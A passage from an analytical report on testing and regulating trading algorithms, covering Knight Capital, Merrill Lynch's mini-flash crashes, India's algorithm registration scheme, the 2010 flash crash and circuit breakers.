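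None of these measures requires a model of other traders. Knight could have found the fault with an isolated test that sent a flagged order to each server, simulated the trades that completed it, and checked whether the server stopped. Seven servers would have passed and one would have failed. Testing only the new code would have missed the fault, because that code worked wherever Knight had installed it, so Knight needed to test the whole system that was about to trade, including the old code it still contained.

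The failure is weak evidence about interaction between algorithms, because Knight's router did not work as designed. Components inside the firm did interact in a sense, since one had recorded the orders as complete while another kept trading. But Knight owned both and could have tested them together without a competitor's code.

Other firms' algorithms probably affected the size of Knight's loss, because Knight was trading against them for 45 minutes. The SEC's figures show that one firm's error can disturb many stocks, but they do not separate the direct effect of Knight's orders on prices from other traders' responses to the price changes. They therefore do not show whether other algorithms amplified or dampened the disturbance.

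The case widened what brokers understood the rule to cover. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so its order against Knight helped clarify the rule's scope. Several of the findings, such as those on installing new code and retesting old code, resembled the requirements of a separate regulation on critical trading systems, which the SEC had only recently proposed and which would not have applied to all brokers. The SEC had used a rule about controlling trading orders to penalise poor software testing, although the rule does not specify any software test.

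### Limits that were too high to work

Merrill Lynch had the automatic blocks that Knight lacked, but set their limits too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) announced a $12.5 million penalty, then the largest under the rule. The SEC found that the firm had disrupted the market on at least 15 occasions between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed a single order of up to 5 million shares, more than 60 days' normal volume. Some other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut these to 50,000 after the investigation began.

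SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a legal summary of the case, describes four hard blocks, based on an order's quantity, its total value, its limit price and whether it duplicated another order. Merrill reviewed these controls periodically and concluded that they were functioning as expected, but the reviews did not consider whether the thresholds were low enough to be effective. Knight's reviewers had made a similar mistake. If a block is set at 5 million shares, a tester who checks only that it stops an order for 5,000,001 will pass it, even if the threshold is too high to be effective.

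Several of the resulting orders came from ordinary human errors. In September 2012, a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco for immediate execution instead of spreading it over the day as instructed, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013, the firm used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99% in under two seconds.

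The fall in Anadarko Petroleum's shares the following month began with a duplicate order. Fortune (2016) reported that a trader, worried that the system might not process an order to sell 400,000 shares, entered another for 150,000 without cancelling the first. The price dropped from over $90 to one cent in less than a second. Merrill's control would have allowed an order for 10 million shares. A check only for identical orders might also have missed the second order, because it was a different size. Merrill said it believed its controls complied with current rules and regulators' expectations, and it settled without admitting or denying the findings.

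These cases show more about the surrounding market than Knight's does. An algorithm that sold the same 381,020 shares gradually over a day might have caused little disturbance, so the danger depended on how many buyers were present when the orders arrived. The SEC found that prices in these incidents recovered within seconds, which suggests that the companies' value had not changed and that the orders had briefly exhausted the available offers to buy. A fixed limit in shares or dollars does not account for the number of buyers, whereas the EU rules require firms to adjust their limits as liquidity changes.

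Still, Merrill's orders were mistakes, and a tighter limit could have blocked them without any test involving other algorithms. Excluding those for Merrill and Knight, the SEC's penalties under the rule by 2016 ranged from $2.44 million for Wedbush to $7 million for Goldman Sachs. Enforcement cases are a biased record of how well the rule works, because investigators see the errors that reached the market and not the ones that controls stopped.

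### How the ban on unfiltered access affected trading

Some market participants feared the rule would slow certain traders more than others. At a 2011 conference covered in Markets Media's *Market Access Rule Debated*, Adam Afshar, who ran an automated investment firm, warned of a two-tier market in which brokers would trade faster than their customers.

The checks slowed some trading but reduced trading costs overall. From 30 November 2011, brokers had to check clients' orders against credit and capital thresholds. In *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) compared trading in the two months before that date with the two months after, using 120 American stocks divided equally among large, medium and small companies.

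Their explanation is that the new checks delayed the fastest orders, which gave market makers more time to update their quotes. If a market maker offers to sell a share at $20.00 and news arrives that makes it worth $20.05, a faster trader can buy at $20.00 before the market maker raises the price. The market maker loses five cents, and market makers recover such losses by charging everyone slightly more. With the delay, some traders who relied on speed also left the market. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the savings went entirely to the traders who dealt at the quoted prices, because market makers compete with one another.

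The *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"* gives the size of these effects. The share of trades that took a new quote within roughly 100 to 200 microseconds fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that took longer than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. The number of quotes fell by about 24% and the number of trades by about 15%. The effective spread, a measure of the cost of trading immediately, fell by about 0.004 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 0.067% of the share price. This saves about 40 cents on a $10,000 trade, which is small for one investor but substantial across the market.

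Several comparisons suggest that the rule caused the change. The researchers found no significant effect around the same date in 2012, which makes a seasonal pattern unlikely. Liquidity also improved more in small and medium American stocks than in Canadian stocks of similar size that did not trade in the United States. Price impact did not fall around 14 July 2011, when the other parts of the rule took effect. This is consistent with the checks against credit and capital thresholds being responsible.

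The study measured speed, trading activity and costs, so it does not show how many erroneous orders the rule prevented. But it provides evidence about interaction, because when each broker added a check to its own clients' orders, market makers elsewhere responded by changing their quotes, which changed what everyone paid. This effect happened to be beneficial, but an isolated test of the control could have measured only the delay.

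### Supervision since then

The SEC's staff published *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* in April 2014, more than three years after the rule took effect. The answers represent the staff's views and are not binding. Law360's *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* called the rule's first decade a textbook example of regulation by enforcement, meaning firms learned what the rule required from the penalties imposed on others. That criticism has some merit, since the Knight and Merrill cases both depended on what counted as reasonable. A fixed numerical limit would have been clearer, but no single figure could suit both a heavily traded stock and one that trades 79,000 shares a day.

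FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has tried to connect the chief executive's annual certification more closely to testing. Its guidance page, *Market Access Rule*, describes periodic tests of a firm's controls as the basis for the certification. The page also refers firms to guidance on supervising algorithmic trading and to a rule requiring people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register. Registration makes these people easier to identify and hold responsible, but it does not involve testing what their algorithms do.

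Some firms still set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds, and some do not document why they consider their thresholds reasonable. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, a compliance summary, lists these among the main findings on the rule in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* adds that firms should match their controls to their type of business and record any changes to limits during the day. A temporary increase can be justified when a client has an unusually large order, but if nobody records or reverses it, the higher limit may still apply when the next mistake happens.

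In its oversight report for 2027, FINRA asks brokerage firms to tighten their controls on artificial intelligence (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). The market access rule already covers any order that an AI agent sends through a broker's connection, because the broker must check an order regardless of how the client decided to place it.

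## India's registration of individual trading algorithms

In India, a stock exchange must approve a trading algorithm before a broker can offer it to clients, and every order from that algorithm carries an identifier. Neither the EU nor the United States requires an outside body to approve each algorithm.

The securities regulator, SEBI, issued its first broad guidelines on algorithmic trading in 2012. Small investors later wanted to automate their trading too, using APIs that let a client's program send orders to a broker's systems. SEBI published a discussion paper on this in 2021 and set rules for it in a circular of 4 February 2025.

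### Who registers what

Many small investors buy or rent an algorithm from a software vendor. Exchanges vet these vendors, which SEBI does not regulate directly, and brokers may deal only with vendors on the exchanges' approved list. The circular makes the broker the principal and the vendor its agent, and a principal generally answers for what its agent does on its behalf. If a vendor's algorithm goes wrong, the client complains to the broker, which is solely responsible for handling the complaint.

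The broker applies to the exchange for permission to use each algorithm, and the exchange then issues its identifier. The broker must seek approval again for any change to the algorithm. Since August 2025, under its *Pre-Trade risk controls* (2025), the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) has rejected orders marked as algorithmic that lack an identifier and orders marked as manual that have one.

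Exchanges must also be able to use a kill switch on orders from a single identifier, which lets the broker's other clients keep trading.

Investors who write their own trading programs must register them, through their broker, only if the programs send more than ten orders a second. The limit applies separately to each exchange and market segment, according to the broker Zerodha's *A comprehensive overview of NSE’s circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025). Investors may share a registered program only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

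Slower programs need no registration, but NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) explains that the exchange treats every order from a client's API as algorithmic and requires a standard tag on it. These clients must also connect from a fixed internet address so that the broker can trace them. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported that the exchange tightened its rules on API access in November 2026.

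The threshold is based on how fast a program sends orders. That speed affects the load on the exchange's computers, but it is a poor guide to the effect on prices, because a slow program can move prices with one very large order. If 1,000 people copy the same strategy from a website and each sends one order a second, none of them has to register, although together they send 1,000 orders a second on the same signals. The standard tag shows that programs produced these orders, but not that the programs share a strategy.

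### White-box and black-box algorithms

The circular divides algorithms into two classes. A white-box algorithm has disclosed, replicable logic, so a user could work out its next order by hand. For example, a program might buy 10,000 shares in equal parts over the day. Exchanges may approve some types, such as execution algorithms, faster.

A black-box algorithm is one whose logic the user does not know and cannot replicate. Its provider must register as a research analyst, a status that SEBI otherwise requires of people who publish investment recommendations. The provider must also keep a detailed research report on each algorithm and confirm to the exchange that it does. If the logic changes, the provider must register it as a new algorithm and write a new report. The circular does not require the provider to submit the report, though exchanges may ask for details of a strategy when they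 investigate.

NSE requires providers' algorithms to run on the broker's own servers, which gives the broker control over the risk checks. Investors who build their own programs run them on their own machines.

The two classes depend on what the user knows, not on the danger an algorithm poses to the market, so the extra duties mainly protect people who buy a strategy they cannot inspect. A white-box algorithm that sells whenever a share falls 2% is easy to understand, but if 5,000 clients use it, they will all sell at once. An exchange that compared the disclosed descriptions could see in advance that many algorithms would act on the same signal, but the circular does not ask exchanges to do this.

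### The phased start

The rules were due to take effect on 1 August 2025. SEBI first postponed them to 1 October at the request of brokers and vendors, and then learned that most brokers still needed more time to change their systems. SEBI (2025) let the brokers that were ready begin on 1 October and set three deadlines for the others:

- by 31 October, apply to register their products for retail algorithmic trading and at least one strategy
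- by 30 November, complete the registration of these products and a few strategies
- by 3 January 2026, take part in at least one mock trading session with all the new functions working

From 5 January, a broker that had missed these deadlines could not take on new retail clients for algorithmic trading through its API. The full framework became mandatory for all brokers on 1 April 2026.

NSE held one of the mock sessions on a Saturday, with two separate rounds of trading. As evidence that they had taken part, brokers had to send the exchange their name and code, the user ID and the type of session, according to a summary of the exchange's notice, *Mock trading on Saturday, November 29, 2025* (2025). These details showed that a broker had attended, but not how well its algorithms had behaved.

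### What exchanges test before approval

Approval of a self-built algorithm starts with a written description. Flattrade, another Indian broker, tells clients in its *General Guidelines for Strategy Approval & Algo ID Allocation* to submit a detailed account of their strategy, which its staff review first.

The exchange also runs conformance tests on the broker's systems and confirms that the required controls are in place. SEBI's *Trading Software and Technology*, a June 2026 draft rulebook chapter that consolidates earlier circulars, lists these controls, which include limits on the price, quantity and value of orders. An algorithm must also account for all its completed, unfilled and unconfirmed orders before it sends more, and must stop automatically if it gets into a loop; Knight Capital's router had no working check of this kind in 2012.

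The draft would also bar exchanges from approving algorithms that may harm efficient price discovery or fair play. Both depend on how the rest of the market responds, but the draft specifies no test for either.

After approval, brokers that offer algorithmic trading must have their systems audited every six months. NSE's *System Audit of Trading Members* (2026) sets 38 checks for each registered algorithm. Auditors must check, for example, whether the algorithm stops when its data feed fails and whether changing its settings could send it into a loop. The auditors' qualifications in information systems suit these questions well, but they would need different skills and a different kind of test to judge how the algorithm affects other traders.

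### Whether algorithms meet in mock sessions

Algorithms from different firms take part in mock trading sessions at the same time. SEBI's *Testing of software used in or related to Trading and Risk Management* (2013) introduced the current system after software malfunctions in India and abroad. It required exchanges to hold a session at least once a month and to plan for maximum participation and enough trading volume. Every user ID approved for algorithmic trading had to join, even if its algorithms had not changed. These sessions create the conditions for an interaction test, which the EU and US rules do not require.

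SEBI later weakened the requirement after market participants asked for relief. Under SEBI's *Testing of software used in or related to Trading and Risk Management* (2020), mock sessions are optional if the exchange offers a simulated environment. The exchange must supply it with market data from at least one trading day in the past month, and each broker with approved algorithms must use it on at least one day a month.

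NSE's simulated environment is open to all its members on every trading day, so several firms' algorithms may be connected at once. It now opens at 4 p.m. for about six hours, according to *Simulated Environment Consolidated Circular* (2026), a summary of the exchange's rules. But each firm chooses its own day, so two firms could meet the requirement every month without their algorithms ever trading with each other.

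The exchange supplies orders to trade against for two hours each evening. NSE's *Simulated Environment* (2025) warns that the test system copies the functions of the live market but not its scale or capacity, and that members should not use it to test performance. The trades involve no real money, so a firm has little reason to trade as it would in the live market.

Some mock sessions have a much narrower purpose. On 2 August 2025, for example, NSE let members try out its new identifier checks, two days before they took effect in live trading. The session was a useful conformance test, but a broker could pass it by sending a few correctly labelled orders.

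Individual investors who run their own programs do not have to join the monthly sessions. NSE's reasons are that the investor bears the profit or loss and the broker runs the risk checks. Neither reason addresses losses the program might cause other traders.

SEBI's *Consultation Paper on Draft Circular for Trading Software and Technology* (2026), open for comment until 13 July 2026, proposes requiring all approved algorithms and their servers to join mock sessions. The existing rule refers only to user IDs. More algorithms would then run together, but exchanges would still need to decide what to measure. NSE already reports to each member which algorithms it used in the simulated environment and how many orders and trades it made. An exchange could also run a session with and without a particular algorithm and compare the price swings.

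The rules for commodity derivatives come closer to measuring an algorithm's effect on the market. Exchanges may not approve an algorithm that takes liquidity away by using up other traders' orders without adding enough of its own. They must record why they expect a strategy to add liquidity, review its effect every six months, and withdraw approval if it does not add liquidity. The review uses live trading, where other participants respond to the algorithm. However, an algorithm that adds orders during six calm months may still cancel them when market conditions worsen.

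### Source code in the United States and order flags in Germany

In November 2015, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed a more intrusive approach, called Regulation AT. It would have required some firms that trade with their own money to register with the CFTC, and would have set standards for testing and risk controls. Firms would also have had to keep their algorithms' source code and show it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena.

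Trading firms objected strongly, because the code contained their most valuable secrets and they feared it would leak. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner, argued that a subpoena lets owners contest a demand before they hand over their property. A revised proposal in 2016 would have required either a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners, but this did not settle the dispute. The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in 2020 and instead adopted broad principles that require exchanges to manage the risk of disruption from electronic trading.

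Access to the code would have helped investigators determine what a program was designed to do and whether someone had changed it after an incident. It would have been less useful for predicting failures caused by programs interacting, because reading two programs separately shows less about this than running them together.

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 is less demanding. Traders must flag orders that an algorithm generated and identify the algorithm, but firms assign the identifiers themselves and no exchange has to approve the algorithm first. This gives investigators much of the traceability of the Indian scheme at a lower cost. The Indian scheme also creates a record, before trading starts, of what the exchange approved, so investigators can compare an algorithm's behaviour with its approved description.

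### What an identifier can establish

Suppose a share falls 5% in a minute. If each order is tagged with the algorithm that placed it, the exchange can quickly total the sales from each algorithm and might find that three account for most of the selling. It can then stop those three and question their brokers. Over a longer period, it could also learn which algorithms tend to trade at the same moment, which would help in building a realistic interaction test.

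However, NSE's automatic check can detect only a missing identifier, not a change to the code behind it. The orders from Knight's old code, for example, would probably have carried the usual identifier for Knight's router. Exchanges must have ways to prevent unauthorised changes, and auditors check that brokers use only registered software, but an audit every six months may come too late.

Approval also gives little evidence of how an algorithm will behave alongside others. If an exchange approves three algorithms in different months, and each sells when prices fall, the identifiers will later show which one sold first, but nobody will have tested the three together. The circular requires new approval when an algorithm changes, and leaves exchanges to specify the other circumstances that require it. It does not itself require new approval when the number of clients using an algorithm grows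 from 100 to 100,000.

No published study yet shows whether the Indian scheme has reduced investors' losses or market disruption. By December 2026 it had applied to all brokers for only eight months. SEBI's draft chapter would have exchanges publish algorithms' share of trading and the action taken against malfunctioning algorithms. These figures will be hard to interpret at first, because better tracing could lead exchanges to detect more malfunctions even if fewer occur.

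Registration is even harder to apply to a system that learns. If a provider retrains a black-box model every night, its decisions may change while its code stays the same. The provider needs a new registration and research report after each retraining if "logic" means the trained model, but the model keeps its identifier if "logic" means the code, even after it starts to trade quite differently. Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026) reports that SEBI is planning guidelines on the use of AI in securities markets.

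One workable compromise might be to register the training method and its limits, save a copy of every version, and add a version number to each order. The exchange could then require new approval if a version's orders differed too much from the approved version's on the same inputs. But a model that learns from live trading also learns from the other traders it trades with, so two copies of one approved algorithm, running at two brokers with different clients, could behave differently after a month. An investigator would need to know which copy sent an order, and when.

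## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. No economic or company news explained such a sudden fall. Investigators reported no faulty program behind the crash, whereas they traced Knight Capital's losses in 2012 to one.

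Staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, took months to work out whose orders mattered. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) described reconstructing even a few hours of trading as an enormous undertaking, partly because firms and venues had no standard way of recording their data. They published their main report on 30 September, according to the CFTC web page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

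### From one order to the whole market

Worrying news about European government debt had pushed prices down all day. Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, wanted to protect the shares it owned against a further fall, so it decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A fund that has sold E-minis gains on them when the index falls, which offsets some of the loss on its shares.

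According to the staff report, the fund used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. It started at 2:32 p.m. New York time and finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier programme of that size had taken the fund more than five hours, because it had entered some orders by hand and used algorithms that also took account of price and time.

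Tying sales to volume is a common way to avoid flooding a market. High volume usually means many buyers, so a seller who accounts for only a small share of the trading should not move the price much.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and seldom hold a position for long. Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought E-minis and sold shares, or units in a fund that tracks the same index, which spread the selling from the futures market to the share market.

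The high-frequency traders soon wanted to sell what they had bought, but few long-term buyers were available. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, almost half of all contracts traded, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then, the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to rise soon afterwards.

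Some individual shares kept falling. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 a minute later. One cent was a "stub quote", a price that a market maker posts to meet a formal duty to quote, without expecting anyone to trade at it. The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades, across more than 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

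### How volume fed the selling

Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, said that much of the day's volume came from high-frequency traders and other market makers passing positions back and forth within seconds. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the CFTC's economists called this "hot potato volume". For example, if the fund sells one contract to a trader who resells it two seconds later to another, who resells it to a third, the exchange records three trades. But the fund has sold only one contract, and nobody has yet agreed to keep it.

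Because the algorithm measured volume, those resales would lead it to sell more. Albert Kyle, an economist who studied the crash with colleagues at the CFTC, made this point in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (2014), a set of lecture slides. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be, though it does not estimate what happened that day.

Let other traders' ordinary business be N = 10,000 contracts a minute, and suppose intermediaries resell each contract the algorithm sells k more times within the same minute. If the algorithm sells S contracts, total volume is N + (1 + k)S, and in the next minute the algorithm sells 9% of that. With k = 5, it sells 900 contracts in the first minute, which adds 5,400 to the volume. It therefore sells 1,386 in the second minute and 1,648 in the third. The increases get smaller, and the rate settles at

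S = 0.09N / (1 − 0.09(1 + k))

In a market replay, volume stays at 10,000 whatever the algorithm does.

| Test or market | Rate towards which selling settles (contracts a minute) | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Market replay | 900 | 83 minutes |
| No resales (k = 0) | 989 | 76 minutes |
| Five resales (k = 5) | 1,957 | 40 minutes |
| Nine resales (k = 9) | 9,000 | 16 minutes |

With nine resales, the algorithm finishes the order before its selling rate settles. Above about 10.1 resales, the rate never settles, because each contract sold leads to more than one further sale in the next minute. The selling then accelerates until the order is complete or someone intervenes.

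In every row, the algorithm sells exactly 9% of the previous minute's volume, so a tester who compared its orders with its specification would pass it each time. The tester could not tell from the replay that the same program could finish five times as fast. The difference in speed comes entirely from k, which depends on the other traders.

The calculation leaves out prices and holds N and k constant, whereas in a real crash some traders leave and others begin selling for their own reasons. It also makes an interaction test look more necessary than it was for this weakness. Someone reading the instruction could have noticed that it had no price limit or minimum duration and added both without simulating other traders. Predicting how much damage their absence would do is harder, because it requires estimating how other traders would respond.

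### The dispute over the cause

According to the staff report, the algorithm worked as designed, selling at the rate the fund had chosen. The harm came from that rate combined with nervous markets, intermediaries who would not hold much, and arbitrageurs who spread the selling. The crash was almost purely an interaction failure, although the fund's choice of settings was at least unwise.

CME Group, which ran the futures market, disputed the fund's importance. It pointed out in October 2010 that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales during the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and it made more than half of its sales while the price was recovering. CME Group had an interest in showing that its market had functioned properly, but these figures are hard to dismiss.

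The algorithm could have followed its instruction and still had this low share, because when volume is rising quickly, 9% of the previous minute's volume is a smaller percentage of the current minute's. But other traders made over 95% of the sales in the worst minutes. Some were reselling contracts that came from the fund and others were selling for their own reasons, so volume feedback can explain only part of the fall.

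The timing of the fund's sales also suggests that heavy selling doesn't always push the price down. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. Volume was still high, but buyers had returned.

Nanex, a market data company, rejected the official description of the algorithm. Flood reported in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* that the algorithm belonged to the fund's broker, Barclays Capital, and that clients had used it for much larger trades without trouble. Eric Hunsader, Nanex's founder, said the trading data showed that the algorithm did respond to price. The CFTC replied that it had interviewed the fund and the broker and stood by its description.

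Hunsader blamed a different trader, who had bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds. The sale filled every visible offer to buy, at all ten price levels. If Hunsader was right, the fund's algorithm worked even better than the staff report suggested. The reseller's program may also have worked as designed, but nobody outside that firm knows what it was designed to do, and Hunsader suspected that the trader wanted to move the price.

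High-frequency traders received much of the public blame. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, tested whether these firms had behaved unusually. Using records of every E-mini trade that identified the accounts on both sides, they picked out accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. They classified the 16 most active of these accounts as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with prices on 6 May and on the three days before.

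The High Frequency Traders did not significantly change their trading pattern as prices fell. Their combined holdings stayed within about 4,000 contracts on all four days, far less than an order for 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts. This coincided with further price falls, but it was consistent with their daily practice of keeping holdings small. The Market Makers, who traded less actively, did change their behaviour.

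This is some of the best evidence from the crash on whether testing an algorithm alone predicts what happens when it trades alongside others. Anyone who had watched the 16 accounts from Monday to Wednesday could have predicted fairly well how they would respond to prices on Thursday, but would have had no reason to expect a crash. However, Kirilenko and colleagues saw only completed trades, so they could not tell whether a firm had withdrawn its unfilled orders. A stable statistical pattern also does not prove that every program followed its specification.

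Traders who see a cheap future normally buy it and sell the matching shares, so arbitrage brings in buyers from other markets. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, found suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down and left the fund to rely only on buyers in the futures market. A test with realistic E-mini traders but no share market would have missed this.

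### The spoofing prosecution

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing and of contributing to the conditions that led to the crash. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao's program typically placed four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices in the E-mini order book. The orders made it look as though many contracts were for sale, so other traders might lower their prices.

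Sarao used the program for more than four hours on 6 May. Its orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book, as Hedgeweek reported from the court's findings, but led to trades in only 81 contracts. In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He also admitted in the civil case that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash, according to the CFTC (2016). A judge sentenced him to a year's home detention in 2020, after what prosecutors called "extraordinary cooperation", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

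Sarao's guilty plea established that he had broken the law, but not how much his orders contributed to the crash. According to the court order, they contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. The program's orders left the order book at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, so they were not pushing the price down at the worst moment, though they might have driven buyers away earlier.

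In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the full order book at one-millisecond intervals. They found a large build-up of sell orders in the hour before the crash, but only far from the current price. On a range of other days, imbalances that deep in the book were almost unrelated to later prices. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the fund's order in an unsettled market was enough to explain it.

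Analysts at the University of Illinois, writing in farmdoc daily, reached a similar view by a different method. On most days Sarao's orders moved the price by about one tick, the smallest possible step, and the analysts found it hard to imagine that starting a collapse. But the effect may be larger on a day when buyers are scarce. Aldrich and colleagues also accept that nobody can rule out that some algorithms treated the distant orders as a signal and prompted other traders to leave.

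If Sarao's spoofing did contribute to the crash, then one of the programs that worked as designed was designed to deceive. An isolated test would have shown it placing and moving orders that rarely traded, which might have been enough to make a compliance officer ask why. But its effect on prices depended on other programs reading the order book and treating those orders as genuine.

The accounts of the crash are hard to test against each other because nobody can rerun the day's trading. Investigators had records of orders and trades, but as Aldrich and colleagues note, outside analysts lacked the specifications of the active algorithms. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", which is still a fair reading of the evidence.

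### The five-second pause

CME's pause mechanism, called stop logic, is designed to interrupt chain reactions of stop orders. Many investors leave these orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level, and one such sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. On 6 May, the exchange's system calculated that the waiting stop orders would push the E-mini more than six index points beyond the last price, so it stopped matching orders.

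For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction like the one that opens each trading day, which sets a single price from the collected orders. In continuous trading, a large seller can sell only to the buyers present at that moment. The pause gave other buyers time to arrive. The price recovered because buyers came back, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling.

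The mechanism had paused E-mini trading several times during the financial crisis of 2008, so the exchange had evidence of how traders responded to it under stress. Aldrich and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the recovery. Public reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 had been increasingly delayed since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started labelling the reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. The pause and the labelling happened very close together, and Aldrich and colleagues call their findings on the delay preliminary. If the delay did matter, part of the market's infrastructure was not working as designed.

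Share trading had no equivalent pause covering every venue. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares whose prices were moving quickly, but other exchanges did not. Some people suggested that orders then went to venues with even fewer buyers, though the final staff report did not consider this a dominant factor. The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered because the Dow fell by less than the 10% threshold, and after 2:30 p.m. a 10% fall would not have halted trading anyway.

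### Circuit breakers as a remedy

Within weeks, the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% in five minutes, trading in it paused for five minutes on all US markets, according to the staff report, as reproduced in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). That September, the SEC extended the scheme to a larger group of companies and some exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. The market access rule followed in November, and the EU's testing rules came later.

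In 2013, US exchanges began replacing these pauses with a system called limit up-limit down. It sets a moving band around each security's recent average price and prevents trades outside it, a rule that would have blocked the sales of Accenture shares at one cent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

The system faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent American shares sharply lower at the opening. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts that day in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds and similar products. The S&P 500 fell by a little over 5%, too little to trigger a market-wide halt, but some funds fell by more than 20% even though the shares they held fell much less.

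The halts themselves probably contributed to this gap. Suppose a fund holds shares in 100 companies. A market maker values the fund by adding up the prices of those shares, and covers its risk by trading them. If trading has stopped in 15 of the shares, the market maker has to guess their prices and cannot trade them to cover its risk. The sensible response is to offer a much lower price for the fund or to stop quoting. One large sale can then push the fund's price to the edge of its own band and halt trading in the fund too. Some funds halted several times, as prices fell and again as they recovered.

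The halts' share of the damage is hard to estimate because they were most frequent where prices were already moving fastest. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange also opened late that morning, which would have made funds hard to value even without halts. Still, the episode shows a weakness in designing a circuit breaker for one security at a time. Each halt followed its rule but removed a price that programs trading other securities relied on. Exchanges later changed the reopening procedure so that a pause can last longer when buy and sell orders remain badly out of balance.

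China's experience was worse. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, halted all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index hit both thresholds, with only a few minutes of trading after the first halt. On 7 January it hit both again, and the market closed about half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

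Economists call the likely mechanism a magnet effect. An investor might want to sell some shares this week, on a day when the index is already down 4%. Without a circuit breaker, the investor can wait to see whether prices recover. With one, an investor who waits may be unable to sell until the next day, so it makes sense to sell now. Buyers have reason to wait for the halt, because they may pay less afterwards. If enough people reason this way, they trigger the halt. After the first halt, the closing threshold was only two percentage points away, which made the incentive to sell even stronger.

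The regulator seems about right in saying that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had produced some magnet effect. A weakening currency and poor economic news gave investors reasons to sell, and the CSI 300 lost about a fifth of its value over January, although the circuit breaker was not in force for most of the month. News alone does not explain as easily why trading reached the second threshold so quickly on both days.

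The CME's pause differed from the Chinese rule in two ways that probably mattered. It lasted five seconds, so traders did not have to fear being stuck in their positions overnight. It also depended on stop orders that other traders could not see in the order book, so they could not easily race to sell before it, whereas everyone in China could watch the index approach the 5% threshold.

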